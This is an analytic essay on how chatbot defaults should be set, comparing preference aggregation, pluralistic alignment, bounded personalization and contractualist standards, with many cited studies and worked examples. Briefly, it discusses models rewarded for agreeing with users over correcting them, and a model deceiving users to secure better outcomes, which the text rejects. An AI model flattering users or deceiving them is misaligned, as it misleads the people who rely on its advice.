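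Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also works in layers. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses adjust Claude's defaults within them, and users adjust what those businesses leave open, for example by asking for blunt or harsh feedback. Anthropic wants Claude to examine requests to loosen a default more carefully than requests to be more cautious. By default, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer an opinion on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

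Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so in the constitution Anthropic also suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. This is a kind of aggregation, but it weighs benefits and harms to those people instead of counting which response they would choose.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, but in practice the two companies treat contested questions much alike. Both expect their models to give every user who asks a contested question a fair account of the main positions, so the default is uniform but its content is pluralistic. Neither company tells its model to give the majority's answer.

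### Asking the public to write the defaults

If one set of defaults applies to everyone, the public has a claim to help write it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in 2023 and reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

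The researchers chose statements by their support across opinion groups rather than their total support. Software grouped participants by how they voted, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the shares together. With two groups of equal size, a statement with 95% support in one and 45% in the other has average support of 70% and scores 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.43. A statement that 68% of each group supports has a lower average but a higher score, about 0.46. The rule favors agreement across groups, much as Community Notes does. Statements that split the groups tend to drop out, so the resulting principles omit the issues that divide people most.

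Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The experiment showed that a public vote can produce usable principles with little loss of ability, but it had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024, and wrote the 2026 constitution itself.

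OpenAI's August 2025 survey asked people to judge responses instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

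The 80% is the average agreement between participants' rankings and one model's reading of the Model Spec, not the share of people who approve of the document. That model had learned from data on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. An average of 80% could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or that a minority disagreed with most of them. All the participants could read English, so the sample excluded much of the world.

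OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and turned them into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model searched for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept, and were less likely to change rules with higher authority. OpenAI did not take the final wording back to the participants.

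OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the survey, lists some of the decisions. OpenAI clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, politician or party, provided the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular readers, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of individual targeting at scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. Rejecting tailored political content is defensible, for the reasons that apply to third parties. But it means OpenAI treated the public's combined preference as advice and kept the final decision.

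### Criteria instead of winners

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released *CoVal*, a dataset from the same survey that records why people preferred one answer to another. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), where numbers further from zero meant they cared more. They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset held 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

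The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while the core version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would get an answer shaped by a moral view they don't share.

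To score an answer against the full version, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much more. A criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person writes and rates 10, and that nobody else sees, also contributes 10, so a strong individual view can count. But if half the raters give a criterion 8 and the other half give it −8, the ratings average to zero and the criterion contributes nothing, as it would if nobody cared about it.

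In a follow-up with 982 participants and new answers to 140 of the prompts, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The researchers also combined the rankings for each prompt by averaging each answer's position, which is equivalent to the Borda rule. The full and core scores correctly predicted which of two answers ranked higher in the combined ranking about 75% of the time. The scores predicted the group's ranking better than individual choices, as one would expect, because averaging removes both random error and real disagreement.

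Hitzig and colleagues say that no way of combining preferences is uniquely correct and that any single score for a divided group encodes a particular compromise. They see the dataset mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and they don't treat the score as a measure of quality. Anyone who objects to a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes, so the method supports the audit argument better than a record of only which answers won.

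### Whether shared standards rule out personalization

Gârbacea calls the choice between shared standards and personalization a false dichotomy, because bounded personalization offers both. This largely answers the audit argument. An auditor can send the same business plan from ten accounts with different histories and check that every reply mentions the implausible sales forecast, even if the wording differs. Equal treatment then means applying the same rule to everyone, which OpenAI and Anthropic already intend to do. Constantin notes, however, that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

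Tailoring answers to each user does make audits harder. Auditors need to test each prompt with many user histories, and outsiders can't see what a chatbot remembers about real people, so a fault may appear only in accounts that nobody tests. Users also lose the simple check of comparing answers with a friend, since a difference no longer suggests that anything is wrong.

The reply is weaker for content that is neither tone nor plain fact. One prompt in the CoVal dataset asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some of its criteria call for those advantages alone, without moral commentary, and others for a discussion of the drawbacks for women. Every sentence in either answer could be true, so a rule that lets tone vary and holds facts constant does not settle which facts to include. Giving each user the selection they like brings back the risk of isolation, but giving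 everyone the same selection means somebody has to choose it. In this case, the choice is built into the core criteria, which require a mention of gender equality.

Bounded personalization therefore still needs limits that apply to everyone. Developers have reason to consider everyone's preferences when setting those limits, along with expert knowledge and the rights of third parties. Within the limits, the shared-standards argument does not justify denying blunt advice to a user who asks for it just because other people prefer caution.

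## The case for pluralistic targets

Supporters of pluralistic targets argue that a model should aim to represent disagreement, which goes beyond letting users change a chatbot's tone. Some of their arguments justify adapting to each user, some justify showing everyone several views, and some justify only keeping better records of who prefers what.

### Customization, information and pluralism as a value

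Sorensen and colleagues first argue for pluralism on the grounds of customization. People bring different purposes and values to the same model, so a model that can express only one outlook is of little use to those who don't share it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products by default but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. The argument assumes that an answer mainly concerns the person who asked for it, which is true of recipes and most advice. It doesn't settle what the default should be, and Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as long as users can override it.

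Sorensen and colleagues also argue that treating disagreement as noise throws away information. Fazelpour and Fleisher, in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), warn that suppressing disagreement without justification can harm both knowledge and marginalized groups. Suppose the four people who prefer cautious advice about the business plan have all lost money in their own businesses. Their choices then reflect experience that the other six lack, and a developer who pools the feedback can't see this. The argument counts against pooled feedback but doesn't settle which target to use, because a developer with an aggregate target could also use that information, for example by giving more weight to people with relevant experience.

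Another argument is that many societies value accepting competing perspectives for its own sake. This would support a pluralistic target even if every user were content with the majority's answer. However, people can tolerate a view without wanting a chatbot to present it as reasonable. Those who think a moral question has one right answer may object, and a developer who adopts pluralism overrules them. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but they consider it fairer than picking one answer.

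Supporters of pluralistic targets also point to research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same system. If one bank rejects a business plan, the applicant can normally try another. If every bank consults the same model, one unfavorable verdict can lead them all to reject the plan. This argument doesn't depend on what users prefer, but a market with several different models might solve the problem as well as one pluralistic model would.

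### The average user

Gârbacea argues that aggregation produces a model for an average user who may not exist. She describes users as clustered, with the average in the nearly empty space between clusters. Whether an aggregate lands there depends on how satisfaction changes as answers move away from people's ideals. Suppose half of users want answers of 100 words and half want 500. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, total dissatisfaction is lowest at 300 words, a length nobody wants. If people care only whether an answer is close to their ideal, 300 words is the worst choice, and the best aggregate serves one half fully and the other half badly.

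Gârbacea says that averaged training fully satisfies no one and that it serves the majority at the minority's expense. These are separate complaints, and only the first requires that the average user match no actual user. The business plan example resembles the second, since six of the ten want exactly the blunt answer.

That complaint becomes stronger when answers vary in many ways at once. If 60% of users are in the majority on each of ten independent matters of style, only about 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power) are in the majority on all ten. Real tastes are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but an answer that followed the majority on every point would still match few users' tastes completely. It might serve most users well anyway. Gârbacea answers this "good enough" argument by saying that satisfied users have never tried the alternative. That is a reason to distrust satisfaction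 surveys, but not evidence that the alternative would be much better.

Gârbacea's claim that personalization would help the four without making the six worse off is true only if the chatbot correctly identifies each user's preference. Suppose it infers preferences from past conversations and is right 80% of the time. The share of users who get the advice they prefer rises from 60% to 80%, but the six who like bluntness are worse off, because they used to get it every time and now miss it one time in five. Letting users state their preferences avoids most of these losses.

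Critics of personalization add that preferences shift with mood, context and the wording of a question. Gârbacea answers that preferences about communication style are fairly stable, while urgency and tolerance for risk should change with the situation, so a system should model the two differently. Instability is still a bigger problem for personalization than for aggregation, because random fluctuations largely cancel out across thousands of people. For example, someone who prefers caution but picks the cautious answer only 70% of the time has about a 78% chance of picking it at least twice in three comparisons. A chatbot that relied on three comparisons would misjudge more than one such user in five.

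### When no answer is acceptable to everyone

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that a single policy, meaning a model's rule for choosing what to do, cannot satisfy groups whose moral judgments conflict. In their setup, each group classifies every action in a given situation as acceptable or unacceptable. A policy achieves universal moral alignment if every group accepts every action that the policy might take. They assume three things:

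- Each group's judgments are internally consistent.
- In at least one situation, one group accepts an action that another rejects.
- The model must give a substantive response, so it cannot satisfy everyone merely by refusing to act.

The conclusion does not follow from these assumptions. A disputed action is a problem only if the model has to take it. Suppose the six find the cautious answer about the business plan unacceptable, the four find the blunt answer unacceptable, and all ten accept the middle answer. All three assumptions hold, but a model that always gives the middle answer is acceptable to everyone.

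The argument needs the stronger premise that, in some situation, no available action is acceptable to every group. This is plausible for some questions. For example, if a terminally ill person asks for help to die, some people think it is wrong to help and others think it is wrong to refuse. Given that premise, the impossibility follows immediately, but only for situations of that kind.

Habib and colleagues also argue that aggregation can produce a policy that fails every group. They imagine several groups that each favor a different action, and a policy that picks among those actions at random. Each group gives its favorite a value of 1 and every other action a small value ε, and it requires an average value of at least τ. With N groups, random choice gives each group an average of

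(1 + (N − 1)ε) / N.

For four groups with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.4, the average is 0.325, so the policy fails all four. But always choosing one group's favorite would produce the same total value and fully satisfy that group, so maximizing the total does not require random choice. Distributional pluralism does recommend giving each answer as often as the population would. The example therefore counts against using this pluralistic target for moral advice, but does not show that aggregation in general fails everyone.

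Adapting to the user helps if people judge only the answers they receive themselves, but moral judgments often extend to the answers other people receive. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never help anyone die will not be satisfied when it refuses only the users who share that view. In such cases neither an aggregate nor a pluralistic target can satisfy everybody, and people need a fair way to decide. Habib and colleagues recommend treating alignment as the governance of moral disagreement, with explicit procedures, respect for vetoes, and data on which options people find acceptable. A developer with an aggregate target could adopt all of these.

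### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Gârbacea and Habib and colleagues both draw on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the middle of the twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, no method for combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions together. In plain terms, the method should

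- work for any combination of individual rankings;
- produce a consistent collective ranking;
- rank one option above another if everyone does;
- not simply copy one person's ranking, whatever the others think;
- compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two.

Majority voting can fail the consistency condition. Suppose three people rank the answers to the business plan from best to worst. One ranks them blunt, middle, cautious, another ranks them middle, cautious, blunt, and the third ranks them cautious, blunt, middle. Two of the three prefer blunt to middle, two prefer middle to cautious, and two prefer cautious to blunt, so the majority preference is circular.

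The Borda rule avoids such circles but fails the last condition. Each person's ranking gives an answer one point for every answer below it. If the only choices are blunt and cautious, blunt wins by six points to four. If there is also a vague answer, which the six rank last and the four rank between cautious and blunt, cautious gets 14 points, blunt 12 and vague 4. The vague answer reverses the result, even though no one ranks it first and no one has changed their mind about blunt and cautious.

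Arrow's theorem shows that every method based on rankings has some defect of this kind, but not that aggregation is illegitimate. People can knowingly accept a flawed rule, as voters do in any election with three candidates, and they can choose the flaw that matters least for the decision at hand. According to the encyclopedia entry, scholars disagree about what follows from the theorem. The political scientist William Riker took it as proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone provide too little information for good collective choices. Welfare functions use the information he found missing. Others have questioned whether Arrow's conditions are as harmless as they seem.

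Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, because Arrow's conditions concern rankings and a reward model produces scores. She draws the more general lesson that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. That lesson is sound, but her conclusion refers to the "impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which the theorem does not establish. Halpern and colleagues use the same body of theory to identify which desirable properties an alignment method violates, so that developers can look for fair principles for combining values. Pluralistic designs are not neutral either, because somebody has to choose the reasonable answers, the permitted perspectives or the population that a model should match.

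### Training a model to cover reasonable views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) shows where these choices enter. The method trains a model to answer a question with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. It starts from a dataset of 218,000 social situations with perspectives that a machine wrote and people reviewed. It then removes near-duplicates and ensures that each situation has at least five distinct reference perspectives.

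During training, the model writes several responses to the same situation. Software measures how similar each perspective listed in a response is to each reference perspective. It pairs two perspectives only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough, then removes both so that no reference counts twice. A response earns reward for the share of references it covers, for avoiding repetition and for following the required format. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

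The main objection to Overton pluralism is that it can create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces this problem to applying the principle of hearing both sides, which suits opinions, to facts that people can check. In the business plan example, whether the sales forecast is believable is largely a factual matter, so a chatbot should not invent a case for it. Whether the user should risk a steady job depends partly on values, so several answers can be reasonable.

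Fu and colleagues' reward doesn't enforce this distinction. A response that covers all five references and adds three distinct but baseless views would still earn full marks for coverage and for avoiding repetition. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring validity, the share of a model's perspectives that people support. The response above would score 100% for coverage but 62.5% (5/8) for validity. Measuring validity requires a list of views that people support, and the result depends on who proposed and judged those views.

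Covering more views also has drawbacks when all of them are reasonable. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of the response, and that long answers are harder to read. It proposes seeking high approval from people on opposing sides of an issue. This approach measures how people react to the whole answer, but it is closer to an aggregate target because somebody must decide how to balance the two sides' approval.

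### Steering by perspective or by profile

Steerable pluralism requires a model to recognize what a perspective implies before it can adopt it. Dierking and colleagues studied this with questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposing cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. After they trained models toward one side, the models became worse at following instructions to answer from the other side.

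Dierking and colleagues then trained the models on a different task, called recognition tuning. Each prompt described one perspective and asked which of the two answers expressed it. This training raised both recognition and steering from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their defaults. The two tasks were worded similarly, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can give everyone the same default and still let users request another perspective.

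A request that names a group instead of describing a perspective raises the risk of stereotyping. If someone asks for the view of older rural voters, the model may exaggerate what those voters share and leave out their disagreements. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories oversimplify people in this way. Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which the groups hardly differ, since a model that invents a difference there is amplifying a stereotype.

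One alternative is to steer by what a person has said or chosen. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model reads a person's earlier ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them. These profiles carried more information about people's ratings than their demographics did, and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. They reduce the need to guess from group membership, but they create a privacy problem because, as Gârbacea notes, a system can infer political views or health conditions from seemingly harmless preferences.

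*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as a kind of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate goal, because predicting what one user wants does not show that a model represents disagreement in a population. The customization argument above supports personalization. Sorensen and colleagues' argument that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation supports Overton coverage instead, because a chatbot that gives all ten people the advice they already favor never shows any of them why the others disagree.

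### Matching a population's answers

To match a distribution of opinion, a developer can train directly on survey results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a small model and a set of 1,506 survey questions. When one survey asked Americans about increasing federal spending on education, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. Ordinary training on a single correct label would push the model toward the most popular answer. Jo instead penalized the model by

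−Σ P(answer) log Q(answer),

where P is the share of people who gave an answer and Q is the probability that the model assigns to it. The penalty is smallest when Q equals P for every answer. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13 on questions kept out of training, compared with 0.22 for the original model on the full set.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a method that needs no training on survey answers. It uses public demographic data to define groups, estimates how opinion varies within and between them, and combines the estimates. Allowing for variation within groups partly addresses the worry about stereotypes. The method still needs a rule for weighting the groups, and equal weights did better in the paper's experiments. As Wu and Bodhwani observe, the effect of equal weights depends on how somebody draws the groups. Splitting one group in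 two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes.

The target need not come from a survey. Dierking and colleagues let a developer choose how often each perspective should appear, then train for high reward while penalizing departures from that choice. In their mathematical analysis, the best compromise gives each perspective a share proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a,

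where a runs from 0 to 1 as the target gains influence. If ordinary training would make the advice blunt 98% of the time and the target is 60%, then a = 0.5 gives blunt advice about 90% of the time. The relative frequency of the different blunt answers stays the same, as does that of the cautious ones.

In practice, Dierking and colleagues' method measures these shares across all the prompts that raise an issue, so the model doesn't have to vary its answer to each one. Users who ask the same question therefore don't get a random choice of answers. But a model could then meet the target by favoring individual choice in every question about work and group loyalty in every question about family. A user who asked only about work would see only one side. Dierking and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose the target.

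### Who sets the limits of personalization

Pluralists want only some behaviors to vary. Sorensen and colleagues see less need for pluralism when a system has a single correct objective, such as winning a two-player game, and they would not want distributional pluralism in customer support. Gârbacea divides a chatbot's behavior into three categories as part of bounded personalization.

| Category | Examples | Gârbacea's reason |
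|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | The effects fall mainly on the user |
| May vary with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people | Adaptation could reinforce harmful patterns |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | The effects reach other people |

For the middle category, she calls for transparency, user control and a way to contest what the system has learned. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a chatbot should tell users when it draws on their profile, let them opt out and delete its memory, and ignore the profile when it is irrelevant.

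The difference between effects on the user and effects on others explains only part of this scheme. A false assessment of a sales forecast mostly hurts the user who asked for it, yet Gârbacea would not let accuracy vary between users. One possible reason is that people can't make their own choices well if the chatbot misinforms them. Another, from the shared-standards argument, is that outsiders can check accuracy against the same facts for every user.

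People will also disagree about which category a question belongs in. When a parent asks for help explaining the family's beliefs about homosexuality to a child, some would let the family decide what the answer says. Others would see a possible harm to the child, who is a third party, and want the same limits for every family. A user setting cannot resolve this dispute, because the dispute is about whether to offer the setting.

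Drawing the boundary is therefore a decision that binds everyone, so the case for an explicit collective procedure applies to it. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposed three tiers: countries or international bodies set outer limits, organizations set narrower ones, and users personalize within both. Gârbacea says that transparent deliberation and procedures open to challenge can make such limits legitimate, as they do for laws in societies whose members hold different values. LaCroix similarly argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that institutions must keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and that affected communities need ways to challenge those decisions.

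These proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that no aggregation can be principled, because institutions that settle such disputes need a rule for making decisions when people still disagree. Pluralists can reply that agreeing on a boundary is easier than agreeing on every answer inside it. The six and the four disagree about blunt advice, but all ten might accept that users should choose their own tone. That reply works well for tone but less well for the parent's question, where the moral disagreement is about the boundary itself. For now, the companies that build chatbots draw most of these boundaries themselves.

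## The case against taking preferences as the target

Supporters of aggregate and pluralistic targets both start from people's preferences but disagree about whether to combine them. Some critics think this is the wrong starting point. They doubt that annotators' answers express preferences, that preferences are a good guide to what is good, or that satisfying preferences is enough to justify an AI system to the people it affects.

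### Answers from people who hold no opinion

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers were so weakly related that many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change greatly when "I don't know" is an option.

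Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotation has the same problem, especially on questions about values. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot from what the wording brings to mind. Some answers are mistakes, and others reflect different interpretations of the question, since "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. If the six and the four disagree about the business plan because they interpreted the question differently, a clearer question might remove part of the split.

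Their evidence comes from annotators who judged the same thing more than once. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, because nothing in the content could explain the change, and 14 as constructed preferences. The 57% covers only cases they had already picked for inconsistency. Among all 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, about a fifth differed by 15 points or more. Some of those gaps may be reasonable, if annotators scored a reply against the other replies they saw beside it.

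In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Random inconsistency does limited damage to an aggregate. Suppose 100 annotators favor a blunt answer over a cautious one by 60 to 40, but 40 of them have no opinion and split evenly. Those with a real preference favor the blunt answer by 40 to 20, so the majority result still matches their preference. If instead 30 of the 60 chose the blunt answer only because it came first, those with a real preference favor the cautious answer by 40 to 30, and the majority result is wrong. Collecting more answers in the same way would not correct this error.

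Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may partly explain this. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for their own ratings to differ by 15 points, so the filter may favor severe annotators over thoughtful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

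Critics of preference targets want developers to test answers before combining them, by repeating some items later, rewording some, reversing the order of some pairs and asking several questions about the same value. Developers would then discard or discount answers that carry no information, improve questions whose wording strongly affects the answers, and apply pluralistic methods to the disagreement that remains. Repeating items won't reveal that annotators interpret "helpful" differently if each annotator is consistent, so developers would also need interviews or statistical comparisons between groups. Full testing is expensive, but even a small set of repeated items would show how stable the answers are.

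Under this criticism, preferences that pass the checks can still serve as a target. When they fail, a 60% majority in favor of bluntness is little reason to make it a chatbot's default, and a model that adapts to each user may be adapting to noise. Disregarding preferences that fail works less well for binding decisions, because a town that ignored residents whose answers wavered would deny them an equal say. The town could instead let people record that they have no opinion, and ask everyone again after a discussion.

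### A fixed floor of objectives

Stable, sincere preferences can still be harmful. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a minimum standard for every model that no group's preferences can lower. The model's objective should be competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Each of these can be tested by something other than approval. Developers can check accuracy against facts and forecasts, competence against results, and honesty against the probabilities the model itself assigns. Kazeev and Phan judge lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably and impersonally.

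Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that people reward something different from what they say they want. Most people say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they rate answers they favor agreement over correction, and raters who can't check the content judge by fluency, confidence and length. Kazeev and Phan would therefore judge advice about a business plan by whether the business succeeds.

Judging by results also gives the model a reason to deceive, since an exaggerated warning might stop someone from pursuing a hopeless plan. Kazeev and Phan rule this out by requiring honesty even when deception would produce better results. The model may choose what to emphasize and when to say it, but may not invent anything. Results are still hard to judge in practice, because a user who takes the advice and keeps the steady job never finds out whether the business would have worked.

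For a chatbot default, the floor rules out an answer that calls the sales forecast realistic, even if all ten people prefer it. It allows both the blunt and the cautious answer if each tells the user that the forecast is not believable, so it does not decide which of the two should be the default. Kazeev and Phan class directness of communication, like individualism versus collectivism, as a legitimate value tradeoff, and they want models to adapt on such questions or present the range of reasonable views. The result would look much like Gârbacea's bounded personalization. In the town's budget, the floor excludes false costings and plans that depend on bribes, but it gives no reason to choose among P, Q and R, so the residents still need an aggregation rule.

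The floor also excludes too little to handle Kazeev and Phan's own examples. They note that about 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary for raising a child properly, and that large majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. But parents may legally hit their children at home in over 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex activity. Kazeev and Phan reply that lawfulness means predictable rules rather than obedience to every statute, but a state can apply a discriminatory law predictably. Accuracy excludes the claim that same-sex attraction is an illness, but not the moral judgment that it is wrong. To exclude that judgment, a developer needs a principle of equal treatment, which no forecast or outcome can verify.

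Some of their evidence on corruption is even weaker as evidence about values. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this and hate that it is true.

### Standards that affected people could accept

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat preferences as evidence of people's values and reasons rather than as the target. They observe that annotators seldom report what they want for themselves, and instead judge how well a response meets a standard the developer has set, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness. On this view, RLHF already teaches models the standards of a role, although developers describe it as learning preferences.

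The distinction affects how to combine the answers. In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up those answers measures enjoyment, but it doesn't show whether the model should generate them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

They also take on the main theoretical argument for aggregation, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences are consistent enough to represent as a utility function, a set of numbers whose expected value the person tries to maximize. Suppose the same holds for the AI system, everyone shares the same beliefs about the facts, and the system prefers one option to another whenever all the people do. Then the system must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities:

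U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the theorem's opening assumption, that people can rank any two options. Someone may be unable to rank a secure job against running a business, because security and independence are hard to measure on one scale. The theorem also doesn't specify how much weight each person gets, so even those who accept it need a further argument for counting everyone equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that no central planner could compute what would best satisfy humanity, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one. Those objections apply to a single AI system that runs the economy for everyone, but hardly to using a survey to set a chatbot's tone.

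They propose aligning each system with the standards of its role, which for a chatbot is the role of a good assistant. A good assistant asked about the business plan would admit that it doesn't know how much risk the user can bear. It would explain what is wrong with the forecast and help the user think through a hard choice, without pretending to know which option is best. It would still learn the user's tastes, but its default would come from an assistant's purpose, not the six-to-four split.

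For systems that affect many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to contractualism, a family of moral theories that justify rules by agreement. In the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's version, a rule is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) defend a related view. They argue that following a user's intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", gives an AI system too little guidance when several parties are involved, and does not justify its behavior to everyone it affects. Their target is whatever principles a fair process produces.

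Aggregating preferences would mean weighing the manager's wish to avoid hiring women against the applicants' interests, and if enough managers shared the wish, it could outweigh those interests. On a contractualist account, the number of managers is irrelevant, because their wish gives the applicants no reason to accept a rule that lets managers act on it.

The town's budget is harder, since every resident has a legitimate claim. One simple way to apply the idea is to calculate how much each resident loses compared with the plan that is best for them. The largest loss is 8 under P, 5 under R and 4 under Q, so Q is the easiest to justify to whoever has the strongest complaint. This calculation is only an illustration, and it puts everyone's gains on one scale, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distrust. In earlier work, Gabriel makes a similar argument that when governments or companies use AI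 in a society's basic institutions, they owe the public a justification and must pay particular attention to the worst-off.

### Disagreement one level up

Somebody has to choose the floor or the standards, and people will disagree about those too. According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), the difficulty is that any such account needs a procedure for separating legitimate differences from preventable harm. Voting on that distinction would aggregate preferences again.

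Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor belongs to a particular tradition. They answer that we can test a factual claim against reality, whereas we can learn how much corruption a society tolerates only from people's attitudes. They would also publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities challenge it. Their answer works for deciding whether a model is accurate, but it works less well for deciding that accuracy should take priority over, say, comforting a dying patient, because that is a judgment about what matters.

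Contractualists try to settle the matter through a fair procedure. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, says the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. One proposal uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, 2023). Behind the veil, a resident of the town has a 60% chance of being one of the six. Someone who wants the best average result chooses R, and someone who wants to avoid the worst result chooses Q. The veil stops people from favoring themselves, but they can still disagree about how much risk to take.

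Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several reasons to think that disagreement would be manageable:

- Developers can use standards that people would agree to if they negotiated, without holding every negotiation.
- When a system barely affects outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own.
- When it could do serious harm to others, all sides have reason to agree at least on minimal safety standards.
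- People can agree on general standards more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

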